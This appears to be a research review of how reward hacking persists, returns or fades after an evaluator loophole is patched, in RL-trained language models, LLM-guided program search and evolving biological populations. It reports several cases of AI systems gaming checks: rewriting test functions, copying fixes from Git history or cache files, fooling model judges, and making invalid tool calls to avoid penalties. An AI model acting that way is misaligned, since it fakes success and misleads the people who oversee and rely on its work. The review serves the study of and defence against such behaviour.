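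A model is more likely to turn to another exploit if it can't earn much reward by solving the problems. Wu and Tang (2026) tested this in *From Rebound to Remedy* with two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained both on medium and hard programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their solutions, though no prompt suggested doing so.

Both models went through the same three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds:

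1. **Failed hacking (roughly steps 0–10).** The models often rewrote the tests, but the new versions still contained checks that their own solutions failed.
2. **Retreat (roughly steps 10–25).** As the rewrites earned little, the models turned to solving the problems. They weren't very good at it.
3. **Successful hacking (from about step 25).** The models went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing.

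By the end of training, Phi hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi succeeded on 1.2% of new problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without that access.

Wu and Tang never repaired the evaluator, so their experiment doesn't measure recovery from a patch. But the retreat from the exploit resembles the early response to a patch. The exploit stopped being worth trying, and honest attempts replaced it. Someone who stopped watching at step 20 might have wrongly thought the problem was over.

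The researchers then varied how much reward the models could get from correct solutions. When given easier problems, Phi kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama solved fewer and did return. In another test, the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, which made honest reward scarcer without changing the problems. Hacking took over sooner in both models when the limit was lower. This is good evidence that scarce honest reward causes the return to hacking, at least in models of this size.

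GRPO's advantage normalization helps explain why. A hack that is the only success in a group of 16 gets a normalized advantage of about 3.9, but if seven honest solutions also succeed, its advantage drops to 1. The same hack therefore gets almost four times as much reinforcement on a problem the model can't otherwise solve.

This may be part of the reason Beigi and colleagues' model recovered so smoothly on the complete tests. It could already solve many of the tasks without cheating, so it could go back to doing that. On much harder tasks, a patch could remove the only behaviour that was earning any reward, and training would then strongly favour any loophole the patch missed.

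### Retraining on a repaired reward

The repair can also be wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), an automatic method for finding and correcting errors in a reward function. The paper tests PBRR on four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. In the traffic task, the original reward is the vehicles' average speed, and the trained policy keeps this high by blocking a motorway entrance so that other cars can't join.

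PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. Someone then judges which of the two behaved better in each comparison. (In the experiments, a simulation based on the true objective made these choices.) The software uses the judgments to learn a correction g for each step of behaviour:

repaired reward = original reward + g

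It then trains a policy on the repaired reward and repeats the process. The method keeps g close to zero wherever the original reward already ranked the two behaviours correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it tends to lower the worse behaviour's score instead of raising the better one's, which is roughly what a patch does when it stops an exploit from scoring.

After two corrections, PBRR performed much better than every alternative on three of the tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic. These results are averages over three random seeds. Some of the other methods got better and then worse as they collected more judgments, because small changes to the reward caused large changes in the policy. PBRR also became less stable when a standard learning objective replaced its own, and the repaired reward wrongly credited the reference policy's poor actions.

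The researchers also trained new policies on the final repaired reward, using different random seeds, and these reliably did well. This is good evidence that the repair worked, but not that a policy can recover from exploiting the old reward, since the new policies never did so. However, if new policies succeed under a repaired evaluator and a policy with a history of hacking doesn't, that history is probably the cause.

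Policies that trained for longer on Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repaired reward did as well or better in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but their performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The repair was good enough for the amount of training used to test it, but with more training, the insulin policies apparently learned to exploit errors that remained in the reward.

### Repairs during laboratories' own training

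Developers of coding agents regularly find and close loopholes. Many training tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public software, so an agent can cheat by looking up the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that found the fix in the project's Git history, its record of past code changes, or copied the missing code from another directory. The developers removed the revealing history and the spare copies, and protected the test files from changes. The agents in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) also searched the Git history and downloaded the original code from the internet. Its developers disabled Git commands, hid the history and blocked most network access.

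*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more systematic approach. After preparing the training environments, the developers had a separate agent look for ways to cheat in them. It found many exploits that they had not seen during training and that their existing precautions missed. They repeatedly closed the exploits and reran the agent until it could no longer cheat successfully in any environment. This shows only that one agent had run out of exploits, and a policy that improves during training may find ones it missed.

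Repairs of this kind block the exploit, so the informative measure is how often the agent still tries it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reports this for one of its models, after removing later commits from the environments and, for many tasks, network access. The model searched the project's history in 21% of its attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 56.6% of the time, slightly less than the 60.0% average, so searching no longer seemed to help. In another 4.3% of attempts, the model retrieved some other trace of the solution, and 72.3% of those attempts passed.

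Both persistence and rerouting could produce this pattern. The model kept searching the project's history after it had stopped being useful, and less often it found an answer elsewhere. But these figures are only correlations. A model may search the history more often when a problem is hard, which would lower the pass rate of those attempts, and programmers have legitimate reasons to read a project's history.

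The Qwen Team then added a judge to filter out poor-quality tasks and a monitor to watch the agent during each attempt. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, the rate of solutions that relied on hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of the same set of problems, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%. Judged by test results alone, the model would have seemed to get worse, although it was solving about 50% more problems without cheating. These are the most encouraging numbers from a laboratory, but they compare results with and without the safeguards, not how many training steps a policy with an established exploit would need to recover.

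When an evaluator includes a model-based judge, the judge can have loopholes too. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, includes an automatic checker that its developers also used as a reward for reinforcement learning. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated strings of code, which led the checker's language model to approve work it should have rejected. The developers then added a general style check, which prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments.

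From the start of training, Wu and Tang penalized hacks detected by a model-based judge. They measured hacking while the models could still access the test function, so the models still had the opportunity to cheat. The penalty reduced the share of attempts that involved hacking from 99.9% to 31.6% for Phi, and from 78.9% to 23.6% for Llama.

Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor, provides the clearest production example of a repair during live training. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they train the model on its interactions with real users and can release a new version every five hours. They originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by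 counting invalid calls as failures.

This exploit could spread without ever earning a reward, so a search for high-scoring hacks would have missed it. Discarded attempts didn't contribute to the updates, so training couldn't reinforce them directly. Presumably, they became more common because each honest failure reduced the probability of a real attempt at a similar task, and some of that probability shifted to broken calls.

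Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward to stabilize its behaviour. Recovery is harder to define here than in a programming contest, because users do want a model to ask about ambiguous requests, and there is no complete set of tests for how often it should ask.

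Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is easier to catch in live training because real users notice when the work is bad. The argument has some merit, and their tests with users of Composer 1.5 showed modest overall gains, including 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But it depends on the reward capturing what users want. It didn't in the case of the clarifying questions, and the developers found the problem by monitoring the model's behaviour.

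More capable models can also find loopholes that earlier ones missed. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 used increasingly sophisticated workarounds as it improved. In one task, to rebuild a deleted feature, it found a leftover cache file, worked out the file's format and recovered part of the missing code. Removing the Git history would not have prevented this. In simulated regulations, Liu and colleagues found that exploitation continued unless a patch repaired the reward function itself.

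The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as a model improves, and that developers must keep improving the evaluator during training. Reports from coding laboratories are consistent with this, though they tend to describe the loopholes that developers noticed. Beigi and colleagues' complete tests held up for 80 steps, but that is too short to settle the question.

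## What happens when a loophole is closed during LLM-guided program search?

In program search, patching the evaluator changes the scores of new programs, but old exploits stay in the archive with their high pre-patch scores. When a copy of a stored exploit fails, the stored exploit keeps its score, and the software may well choose it as a parent again. Recovery therefore works differently than in reinforcement learning, where each failed exploit can push the weights away from exploiting.

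### How stale scores keep an exploit in use

Suppose an archive holds 200 programs. Sixty of them exploit a loophole and score 1.0, the maximum, while the best of the other 140 scores 0.7. An engineer patches the evaluator so that the exploits would now score 0, but leaves the archive and its stored scores unchanged.

What happens next depends on how the software picks parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses a rule from OpenEvolve's settings, which draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of programs by score and 30% from the rest. If the archive is a single population, the top fifth contains 40 programs, all of them exploits. The other 160 programs include the remaining 20 exploits. The probability that the next parent is an exploit is therefore

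0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20/160 = 0.74

So exploits make up 30% of the archive but supply 74% of the parents.

If nine in ten programs written from a parent that relies on the loophole also rely on it, and none written from other parents do, about 66 of the next 100 programs will rely on it. The patched evaluator will score all of those 0. Reporting these failures in the prompt might help the language model avoid them, but the model's weights stay fixed.

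The true number could be higher than 66. In the same paper's experiments, OpenEvolve's prompts also included the three highest-scoring programs and two others for variety. In this example the top three are all exploits, so a model working on a program that doesn't use the exploit still sees three apparently perfect programs it could copy. OpenEvolve also divides the population into *islands* and periodically copies the best programs from each island to its neighbours, which could spread the exploits to islands that had none.

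If the archive is full and the software deletes the lowest-scoring programs, the exploits stay indefinitely, because no legitimate program can score above 1.0. The software will also return an exploit as its best result at the end of the run.

Some archives have a further problem because they keep only one program of each kind. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CacheCraft, whose archive has cells for programs of different lengths and styles. A new program replaces the one in its cell only if it scores higher, so an exploit that kept its old score of 1.0 would block every honest program that belonged in that cell.

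CacheCraft's parent selection offers some protection because it weights a program's score at 0.7 and its recency at 0.3. If both run from 0 to 1, a brand-new honest program with a score of 0.7 gets a total of 0.79, while the oldest exploit, with a score of 1, gets 0.70. But the honest program has to get into the archive before it can be chosen as a parent.

### Rescoring, deleting and restarting

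The engineer could instead rescore the archive, delete programs from it or restore an earlier copy. The table compares these options under the same assumptions.

| Response | Exploits in the archive | Chance that the next parent is an exploit | Exploits among the next 100 programs | Highest stored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the old scores | 60 | 74% | 66 | 1.0, from an exploit |
| Rescore all 200 programs | 60, with a score of 0 | 11% | 10 | 0.7 |
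| Delete the exploits and all their descendants | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.7 or lower |
| Restart from an archive saved before the first exploit | 0 | 0% | 0 | Best honest score at that time |

Rescoring gives most of the benefit of deletion. The exploits fall out of the top fifth and become parents only through the 30% of draws that come from the rest of the archive. If the software deletes the lowest-scoring program whenever a better one arrives, the last exploit will be gone after about 65 new programs. The main drawback is computing time. CacheCraft's main run took about 8.5 minutes per iteration, including the time to write each program, so rescoring 200 programs at that rate could take up to 28 hours.

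Rescoring lowers the scores of only the exploits that the patch catches, though. If ten of the 60 exploits still pass the new evaluator, they will be the ten highest-scoring programs in the archive. The next parent will then have a 27% chance of being an exploit, and the search is likely to shift toward whatever those ten have in common. Rescoring also can't bring back legitimate programs that the software discarded to make room for exploits.

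Deleting a whole lineage is risky because a descendant of an exploit may have lost the exploit and kept a useful improvement. The program that scored 0.7 could be one of these. Ancestry also doesn't reliably show which programs contain the exploit, since the language model can copy code from any program in its prompt. It would be safer to rescore every program and delete only those whose scores collapse. This takes the same 200 evaluations and keeps every program that doesn't depend on the exploit.

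Restarting from an earlier archive discards legitimate progress along with the exploits. The engineer must also know when the first exploit appeared, which may be well before anyone noticed it. But an old archive may contain legitimate programs that exploits later displaced. An engineer with enough computing time could add these programs to the current archive and rescore everything together.

### CacheCraft's repaired programs

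No published study of program search seems to have patched the evaluator and then measured how long the search took to recover by itself. CacheCraft comes closest, because Poudel and colleagues report scores from before and after a repair.

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a *KV cache*. CacheCraft evolves short programs that decide which tokens to keep when there isn't room for all of them. The researchers ran four 500-iteration searches and tested the best program from each on RULER, a benchmark for long prompts. The programs were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. Two of them scored 95.6, almost the same as the model's 95.7 with nothing discarded.

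Poudel and colleagues found that these two programs kept every token. The original code rearranged the list of tokens so that the k most important came last, then returned the last k. A mutation had removed the final `[-k:]`, so the program returned the entire list, and the evaluator never checked the list's length.

The researchers patched the evaluator to reject any program that kept the wrong number of tokens. They also restored the missing code in both programs by hand and retested them, and the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. An existing method called ChunkKV scored 69.2, and the best policy from CacheCraft's other runs scored 84.6.

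The exploit had therefore added 27.4 points to one score and 68.6 to the other. These numbers show how good the programs were without the exploit but don't measure unaided recovery, because the researchers made the repair themselves. To measure that, they would have had to resume both searches with the patched evaluator and count the programs needed to reach a good score without the exploit.

The searches might have repaired the missing code quickly, since it is only a few characters long, but the repair would have brought the second program's score only to 27.0. Once a program keeps every token, how it ranks them no longer affects its score, so selection can't preserve a good ranking method. This may explain the second program's low score, although its ranking could also have been poor before the exploit appeared.

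The first program shows why deleting exploits can be wasteful. Once repaired, it scored far higher than the best programs from the two searches that hadn't used the exploit (28.9 and 20.6). Deleting it would have discarded the best ranking method from the four searches, unless the archive still held an ancestor with a similar method and no exploit.

### The incident at iteration 1264

The same exploit reappeared in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. By iteration 1073, the search had found a program without the exploit that scored 90.70 when discarding 83% of the cache, within about half a point of CacheCraft's best policy. By iteration 1264, a new program had overtaken it with a score of 95.61, and the search did not retain the earlier one. The new program also lacked the `[-k:]` and kept every token.

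This time the mutation was outside the part of the file that the researchers had marked for the language model to edit. OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention the markers, and the software accepted changes anywhere in the file.

Poudel and colleagues attribute both incidents to the lack of a working check on the number of tokens. Such a check would have rejected the program wherever the mutation was, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that the search got around a patch.

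The researchers treated the program from iteration 1073 as the run's result and discarded the later score. This resembles restarting from an earlier archive, except that they didn't continue the search. No program in the archive at iteration 1073 can have used this kind of exploit, because it would have had the highest score. Restarting from there would therefore have meant losing at most 191 iterations, or about a day of computing, judging by the week the researchers allowed for each run.

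Poudel and colleagues suggest changing about ten lines of OpenEvolve so that it rejects edits outside the permitted region. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves the software around a coding agent and already enforces a similar rule. The system reverts changes to files outside the directories assigned to the current step. It also rejects a new version that removes one of its parent's self-tests, because deleting a failing test is the easiest way to pass.

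### How often a language model writes new exploits

Removing exploits from the archive doesn't stop the language model from writing more. In Vesper, the search system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a second agent reads each program after the evaluator has scored it and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that the agent flags as exploits can't become parents.

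The task was to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A second agent flagged programs that used exploits, and flagged programs never became parents. This is a permanent filter rather than a mid-run patch, but it largely separates new exploits from inherited ones. With gpt-5.2-codex writing the programs, the agent flagged an average of 26 out of 338 programs per run, or 7.8%. The model must have written most of these exploits afresh, apart from any it inherited from programs whose exploits the agent missed.

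At a similar rate, the number of exploits among the next 100 programs in the worked example would rise from 0 to about 8 after deletion, and from 10 to about 17 after rescoring. These exploits would do little lasting damage if the patch caught them, but they would use up evaluations.

The rate was about twice as high, at 16.6%, when the coding agents could also search a database of previous attempts. They may have picked up ideas for exploits there, but the experiment included only two runs of each version, so the difference could be due to chance. With a smaller model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the second agent flagged nothing.

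The paper concludes that more capable models produce more exploits. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two models and one task, and the agent that flagged exploits could have missed some or flagged legitimate programs. Poudel and colleagues recommend using a stronger language model because they expect it to be more likely to respect editing limits that the software doesn't enforce, though they didn't test this. Their expectation is in some tension with the paper's conclusion, but both could be true if a stronger model is better at following the rules it is given and at finding loopholes that no rule mentions.

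Barring the flagged programs made little difference to the best valid score. The paper says that detection improved the results for gpt-5.2-codex, but its table shows the same best valid score, 2.63599, with and without detection when the agents had no access to the database. When they had access, the best score was slightly lower with detection (2.63110) than without it. Without detection, some programs had scores above 10 billion, and the researchers removed any score above 3 before choosing the best.

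Stale or false scores may therefore do less harm than the worked example suggests. Legitimate lineages could have survived on some islands or through the 30% of parents drawn from lower-scoring programs. But the exploits could also have appeared late in the runs, after the search had found its best legitimate program. And 2.63599 is slightly above AlphaEvolve's result of 2.6358, so detection may have had little room to improve the result.

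### Gains that disappear on new tasks

A fixed set of test tasks can also be a loophole, because a program can improve its score by adapting to those tasks in ways that don't work on other tasks. The extreme case is hardcoding, or writing the expected answers into the code. Replacing the tasks would work like a patch, and the scores in the archive would again be out of date.

Yu and colleagues used the original developers' software to run the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own code, on SecRepoBench, a set of secure-programming tasks. The agent's success at blocking known attacks rose by 20.0 percentage points on the tasks used for evolution but didn't improve on a separate set with unfamiliar kinds of crash. On BaxBench, another secure-programming benchmark, the corresponding gains were 10.7 and 3.6 points.

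These results are averages over three runs, but each set contained only about 30 tasks, so one task was worth more than three points. Hardcoding would produce this pattern, but so would an agent that had legitimately become good at preventing a few familiar kinds of attack. The researchers also didn't continue evolving the agent on the new tasks, which would have shown whether it could recover the lost gains.

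Yu and colleagues report a spurious perfect score in their experiments. They conclude that any rule that accepts new versions based on training feedback alone can be exploited, and that developers need to check progress on separate tasks.

### What developers and users recall

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of unexpected behaviour in AI research, most of them directly from the researchers involved. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on Rainbow Teaming, a system that evolves prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers. It uses the same kind of archive as CacheCraft, but searches over prompts instead of programs.

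The first version scored each prompt with a classifier that estimated the probability that the model's answer was unsafe. Some evolved prompts were so unusual that the classifier mistook safe answers for unsafe ones, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. The researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers, which Samvelyan says was harder to fool.

His account gives no figures and doesn't say whether the team rescored the old archive or started a new one. That choice could matter less if the judge compares answers from each new prompt directly with answers from the prompt it would replace, because an ineffective prompt then couldn't stay in the archive on its old score. A prompt that also fools the new judge would still stay.

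Dharna and colleagues also describe an exploit that gave programs false labels instead of false scores. ACES generates programming puzzles and sorts them in an archive by the skills they require. One language model writes the puzzles and another labels them. In a version that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described a puzzle as needing advanced skills, and the second model labeled the puzzles to match. Much of the code was simple and had nothing to do with its labels, though the archive appeared to contain a wide variety of puzzles.

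The developers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. In an archive like this, rescoring the stored puzzles wouldn't be enough, because many of them would be in the wrong cells. Relabelling them could make puzzles that had seemed different compete for the same cell, which would shrink the archive.

Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve describe closing loopholes as a routine part of the work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 of them through three months and more than 2,300 experiments. One participant said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but its programs still exploited loopholes in that function. One program created a new type of list and redefined its length.

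Before an experiment starts, another AI agent checks the setup for known kinds of exploit. The researchers found this useful, but exploits still often appeared during the search. When they did, the participants usually stopped the experiment, changed the setup and started again. One representative user started with a series of short runs and refined the setup before trying runs of several days.

This is sensible because short trial runs use little compute, and restarting avoids old scores if the new run begins with a fresh archive. But as a result, these experiments provide little evidence about how a search recovers from a patch. Bäuerle and colleagues logged the evaluation function and the family tree of programs for every experiment. Those logs could be used to count the repairs each problem needed and measure how often an exploit returned after a restart, but their published findings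 on exploits come from what users told them and how those users worked.

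## Do evolving populations lose a trait once it stops paying?

Evolving populations often lose a trait that no longer benefits them, but this depends on how much keeping the trait reduces fitness and whether the population can still evolve a better variant. The evidence comes from laboratory biology and simulated evolution, where researchers have often changed the selection conditions mid-experiment. These populations have no trained weights, so they show what selection can do by itself.

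### Ofria's screen for fast replicators

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes, describes how Charles Ofria's digital organisms got past a screen twice. The organisms are small programs that copy themselves. Those that perform certain tasks get to run faster, so they replicate faster.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations without faster replication confounding the results. He therefore paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

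Replication rates stayed constant at first, then started rising. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. A fast mutant that halted during the test looked slow, so it survived and replicated quickly in the normal environment.

Ofria then patched the test by drawing its inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now randomly performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task with probability q passes the test with probability 1 − q, then benefits from the task in the normal environment with probability q. The chance of both is q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half.

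The successful fix tracked replication rates along each lineage and deleted any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. It probably worked because it relied on how organisms actually replicated, so behaving differently in a separate test no longer helped them.

Selection alone produced this rerouting, and no organism needed to understand the screen. The system deleted the fast mutants it could detect, so the ones it missed multiplied. The process doesn't depend on genetics, and program search could produce the same result whenever the evaluator runs programs under conditions that differ from their eventual use. The account doesn't give the number of generations, so we can't tell from it how quickly rerouting happens.

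In other anecdotes from the collection, closing a loophole led to a new exploit in one case and to the intended behaviour in another. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, and tall creatures then fell head first and swung that block into the air. In a video game called NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls, and once the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls as intended. Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions, so their stories aren't evidence of how often a patch succeeds.

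### Reverse evolution in fruit flies

Biologists call a return to an ancestral state *reverse evolution*. Henrique Teotónio and Michael Rose studied it in fruit flies that had spent 100 or more generations under selection for surviving starvation or for reproducing early, midway or late in life. They returned 25 of these populations to the ancestral conditions for 50 generations. *History matters* (Wells, 2000) reports that some traits returned completely to their original values, some didn't change significantly, and others reverted quickly at first and then stalled.

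Hybrids between populations should have had more genetic variation, yet they followed similar patterns, which suggests that a lack of variation did not cause the populations to stall. According to Wells, the pressure to revert varied with the characteristics each population had evolved. A trait may persist if it does no harm under the restored conditions.

That probably carries over to program search. A program might try an exploit first and use a genuine solution if the exploit fails. After a patch, it would score as well as a program with only the genuine solution, so selection would not remove the exploit. The leftover code would disappear only by chance, or if the evaluator penalized long or slow programs.

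A population can also regain its old performance without fully regaining its old genetic makeup. In *Experimental evolution reveals natural selection on standing genetic variation*, Teotónio, Chelo and colleagues (2009) tracked variants on one chromosome in flies through 50 generations of reverse evolution. The flies returned fully to ancestral levels of adaptation, but the variant frequencies returned only partway.

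The newest experiment found a much more complete reversal. In *Beyond fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) took flies bred on a 10-day cycle, which favours early reproduction, and flies bred on a 28-day cycle, and switched ten populations in each direction. The oldest early-reproducing populations had been on the 10-day cycle for about 1,200 generations.

After about 12 generations on the longer cycle, the early-reproducing flies still had very different death rates from established late-reproducing flies, but after about 51 generations the researchers could no longer detect a significant difference. Late-reproducing flies moved to the shorter cycle had largely converged with established early-reproducing flies by generation 33 and showed no significant difference by generation 143. The timing of development also converged in both groups.

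The reversal was surprising because the early-reproducing populations seemed to have lost much of their genetic variation. At 38,227 of the sites that responded to the swap, ordinary sequencing had found only one variant in all ten populations. Yet a second variant appeared at each of these sites in at least six populations, and by generation 65 the second variants had reached an average frequency of 25%.

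Deeper sequencing of one original population found rare variants, with an average frequency of 1.6%, at many sites that had looked fixed. If that frequency was a typical starting point, the selection equation from the two-behaviour model implies that these variants had an advantage of a little under 5% per generation. Even a weak advantage can bring back a trait in a few dozen generations if some carriers remain.

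The genomes also moved back towards those of the established populations, and the researchers found no site that still differed significantly. But they counted only frequency differences of at least 0.3, so many smaller differences could have remained. They also acknowledge that the flies on the longer cycle may still be adapting.

Arnold and colleagues argue that selection kept the rare variants from disappearing, possibly because a variant that harms one aspect of a fly's life helps another. Program search has no direct equivalent. Flies also reproduce sexually, which shuffles variants at thousands of sites into new combinations, while an evolved program usually inherits most of its code from one parent. An archive of 200 programs also can't hold a variant rarer than one in 200. An engineer who wants a reserve of intended programs would have to design the archive to keep them, for example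 by reserving space for programs that work in different ways.

### Why antibiotic resistance can outlast the drug

Antibiotic resistance usually makes bacteria grow more slowly when there is no drug. Withdrawing the drug should therefore favour sensitive bacteria, much as a patch should favour programs without the exploit. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* (MacLean and Vogwill, 2014) describes an experiment by Schrag and Perrot that tested this. They started *E. coli* populations from streptomycin-resistant clones and let them evolve without the drug. The bacteria stayed resistant because they acquired *compensatory mutations*, which reduce this slowdown in growth without removing the resistance.

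*Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes* also reports that streptomycin-resistant bacteria became 2–4% fitter through compensatory mutations without losing resistance.

Compensation can also make it costly to go back. Here is an example with made-up growth rates, except that the 20% cost of resistance matches the average that MacLean and Vogwill give for mutations of this kind:

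| Type of bacterium | Growth rate without the drug |
|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1.00 |
| Resistant | 0.80 |
| Resistant, with a compensatory mutation | 0.95 |
| Sensitive, with a compensatory mutation | 0.85 |

A resistant bacterium can raise its growth rate from 0.80 to 1.00 by reversing its resistance mutation, but this requires one particular change to its DNA. Many different mutations can compensate for the slower growth, so compensation usually happens first and raises the rate to 0.95. Reversing the resistance mutation then lowers the rate to 0.85, because the compensatory mutation is harmful without resistance. Losing the compensatory mutation instead lowers it to 0.80. The bacterium would have to reverse both mutations to reach 1.00, and selection works against either first step.

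Reversal is rare even without compensation. MacLean and Vogwill estimate that a population of a million bacteria produces a given reversal only about once in 10,000 generations, and chance eliminates most of those mutants while they are still few. But sensitivity returns quickly if some sensitive bacteria survive the treatment. MacLean and Vogwill's model of competition between the two types is essentially the selection equation used earlier. If resistance reduces fitness by 20% and one in a thousand survivors is sensitive, the model predicts that sensitive bacteria will make up half the population after about 31 generations.

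MacLean and Vogwill think this explains why resistance often persists in the laboratory but declines in patients. Laboratory experiments usually start from a single resistant clone, whereas treatment rarely kills every sensitive bacterium in a patient. In one study of children treated with amoxicillin, resistance in one group of bacteria returned to its earlier level within 12 weeks. The explanation is plausible, though patients can also pick up sensitive bacteria from other people, which would also make resistance decline.

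Laboratory bacteria can lose antibiotic resistance when grown without the drug. Dunai, Spohn and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion*, took 23 resistant strains of *E. coli*, each with 2 to 13 mutations, and grew six populations of each without antibiotics for about 480 generations. Of the evolved lines, 71 had become significantly fitter, and the researchers tested these against the drugs their ancestors resisted. Resistance fell in 54.8% of the 195 combinations of line and drug. The bacteria often lost resistance to tetracycline but usually kept resistance to kanamycin.

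The researchers sequenced 15 of the evolved lines and found that none had reversed an original resistance mutation. Instead, mutations elsewhere in the genome had restored some of the growth and also lowered resistance.

The 54.8% probably overstates how often resistance declines in general. Dunai and colleagues chose only the 23 of 60 original strains in which resistance reduced fitness, and then tested only the lines whose fitness had improved. Where resistance doesn't reduce fitness, selection to lose it is much weaker.

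The importance of survivors should carry over directly to program search, but compensation carries over less well. If a patched exploit scores zero, the search can't improve the program without making the exploit unnecessary or finding another loophole. If the patch only deducts points, the search may recover those points while keeping the exploit. Other parts of the program may then depend on the exploit, so deleting only the exploit would lower the score.

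Bacteria take a long time to reverse a trait mostly because they have to undo a particular mutation, one change at a time. A language model can delete an exploit and rewrite the surrounding code in a single edit, which avoids the low-scoring steps in between.

### Alternating between goals

A population can also become good at switching back to an earlier behavior. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, built on earlier simulations by Kashtan and Alon in which the goal changed repeatedly. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates, with each circuit encoded by a string of bits that acted as its genome. Each circuit had four inputs, and its score was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right answer.

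One goal was to output 1 if x and y differed or if w and z differed. Another was to output 1 if x and y were equal or if w and z differed. These goals share most of their structure but disagree on half of the input combinations, so a circuit that computes one perfectly scores only 50% on the other. The researchers switched goals every 20 generations, in runs of 100,000 generations.

After a few thousand generations, the populations often adapted to a switch of goal within one generation, usually through one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved towards a single goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt to their first switch.

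The populations stored this memory in their genomes. Many different genomes produce a perfect circuit for the first goal, but some are closer than others to a perfect circuit for the second. When the goal switches, the descendants of the closer ones adapt first and take over. When it switches back, selection favors genomes that are close to a perfect circuit for the first goal. After many switches, the population consists of circuits that can switch from meeting one goal to meeting the other through a change at one key position. Parter and colleagues call these positions *genetic triggers*.

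This memory doesn't require a varied population. Populations that evolved under changing goals were less varied than those with a fixed goal, because each individual was already close to the alternative. Simulated gene networks can develop a similar ability. In *Evolution of Evolvability in Gene Regulatory Networks*, each switch of target required nine genes to change state. Late in a typical run, the best individuals had changed eight of them within 10 time steps.

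A population could therefore rebound quickly, as Beigi and colleagues' reinforcement learning run did in 22 steps, without training any weights. An evolved program might contain an exploit that a single condition turns off. It would score normally after a patch, but one edit could restore the exploit if the loophole reopened. CacheCraft's exploit required only deleting `[-k:]`, so a working program was one short edit away from it even without any history of switching.

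The specialized triggers in Parter and colleagues' circuits evolved over many switches, so a single patch probably wouldn't produce them, but repeatedly opening and closing the same loophole might. Later rebounds would then be faster partly because of the earlier tests, so comparisons should use a fresh copy of the population for each test.

The memory can also fade quickly. Parter and colleagues permanently fixed the goal for populations that had evolved under changing goals. With even slight pressure for smaller circuits, their readiness to change declined within a few tens of generations. In program search, a small penalty for length might similarly remove dormant exploits, but it could also remove useful code or favour a short exploit over a longer solution.

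Circuits that had evolved under changing goals also adapted faster to new goals built from the same kinds of parts, but had no advantage on randomly chosen ones. This suggests that a population that has been through one patch will adapt faster to a second only if the two patched tasks have a lot in common.

A higher mutation rate may give a more general advantage. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* tested organisms from constant, cyclic and random conditions on 127 new tasks for 30,000 generations. With a fixed mutation rate, the conditions they came from made no marked difference. When the rate could evolve, organisms from cyclic conditions whose mutation rates had risen performed a median of 42.3 tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor.

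### Measuring recovery and speeding it up

Computer scientists study the same problem as an engineering task under the name *evolutionary dynamic optimization*. They run an evolutionary search, change its scoring function partway through, and try to help it find good solutions again. The theorem by Dang and colleagues about populations that follow a moving target belongs to this field.

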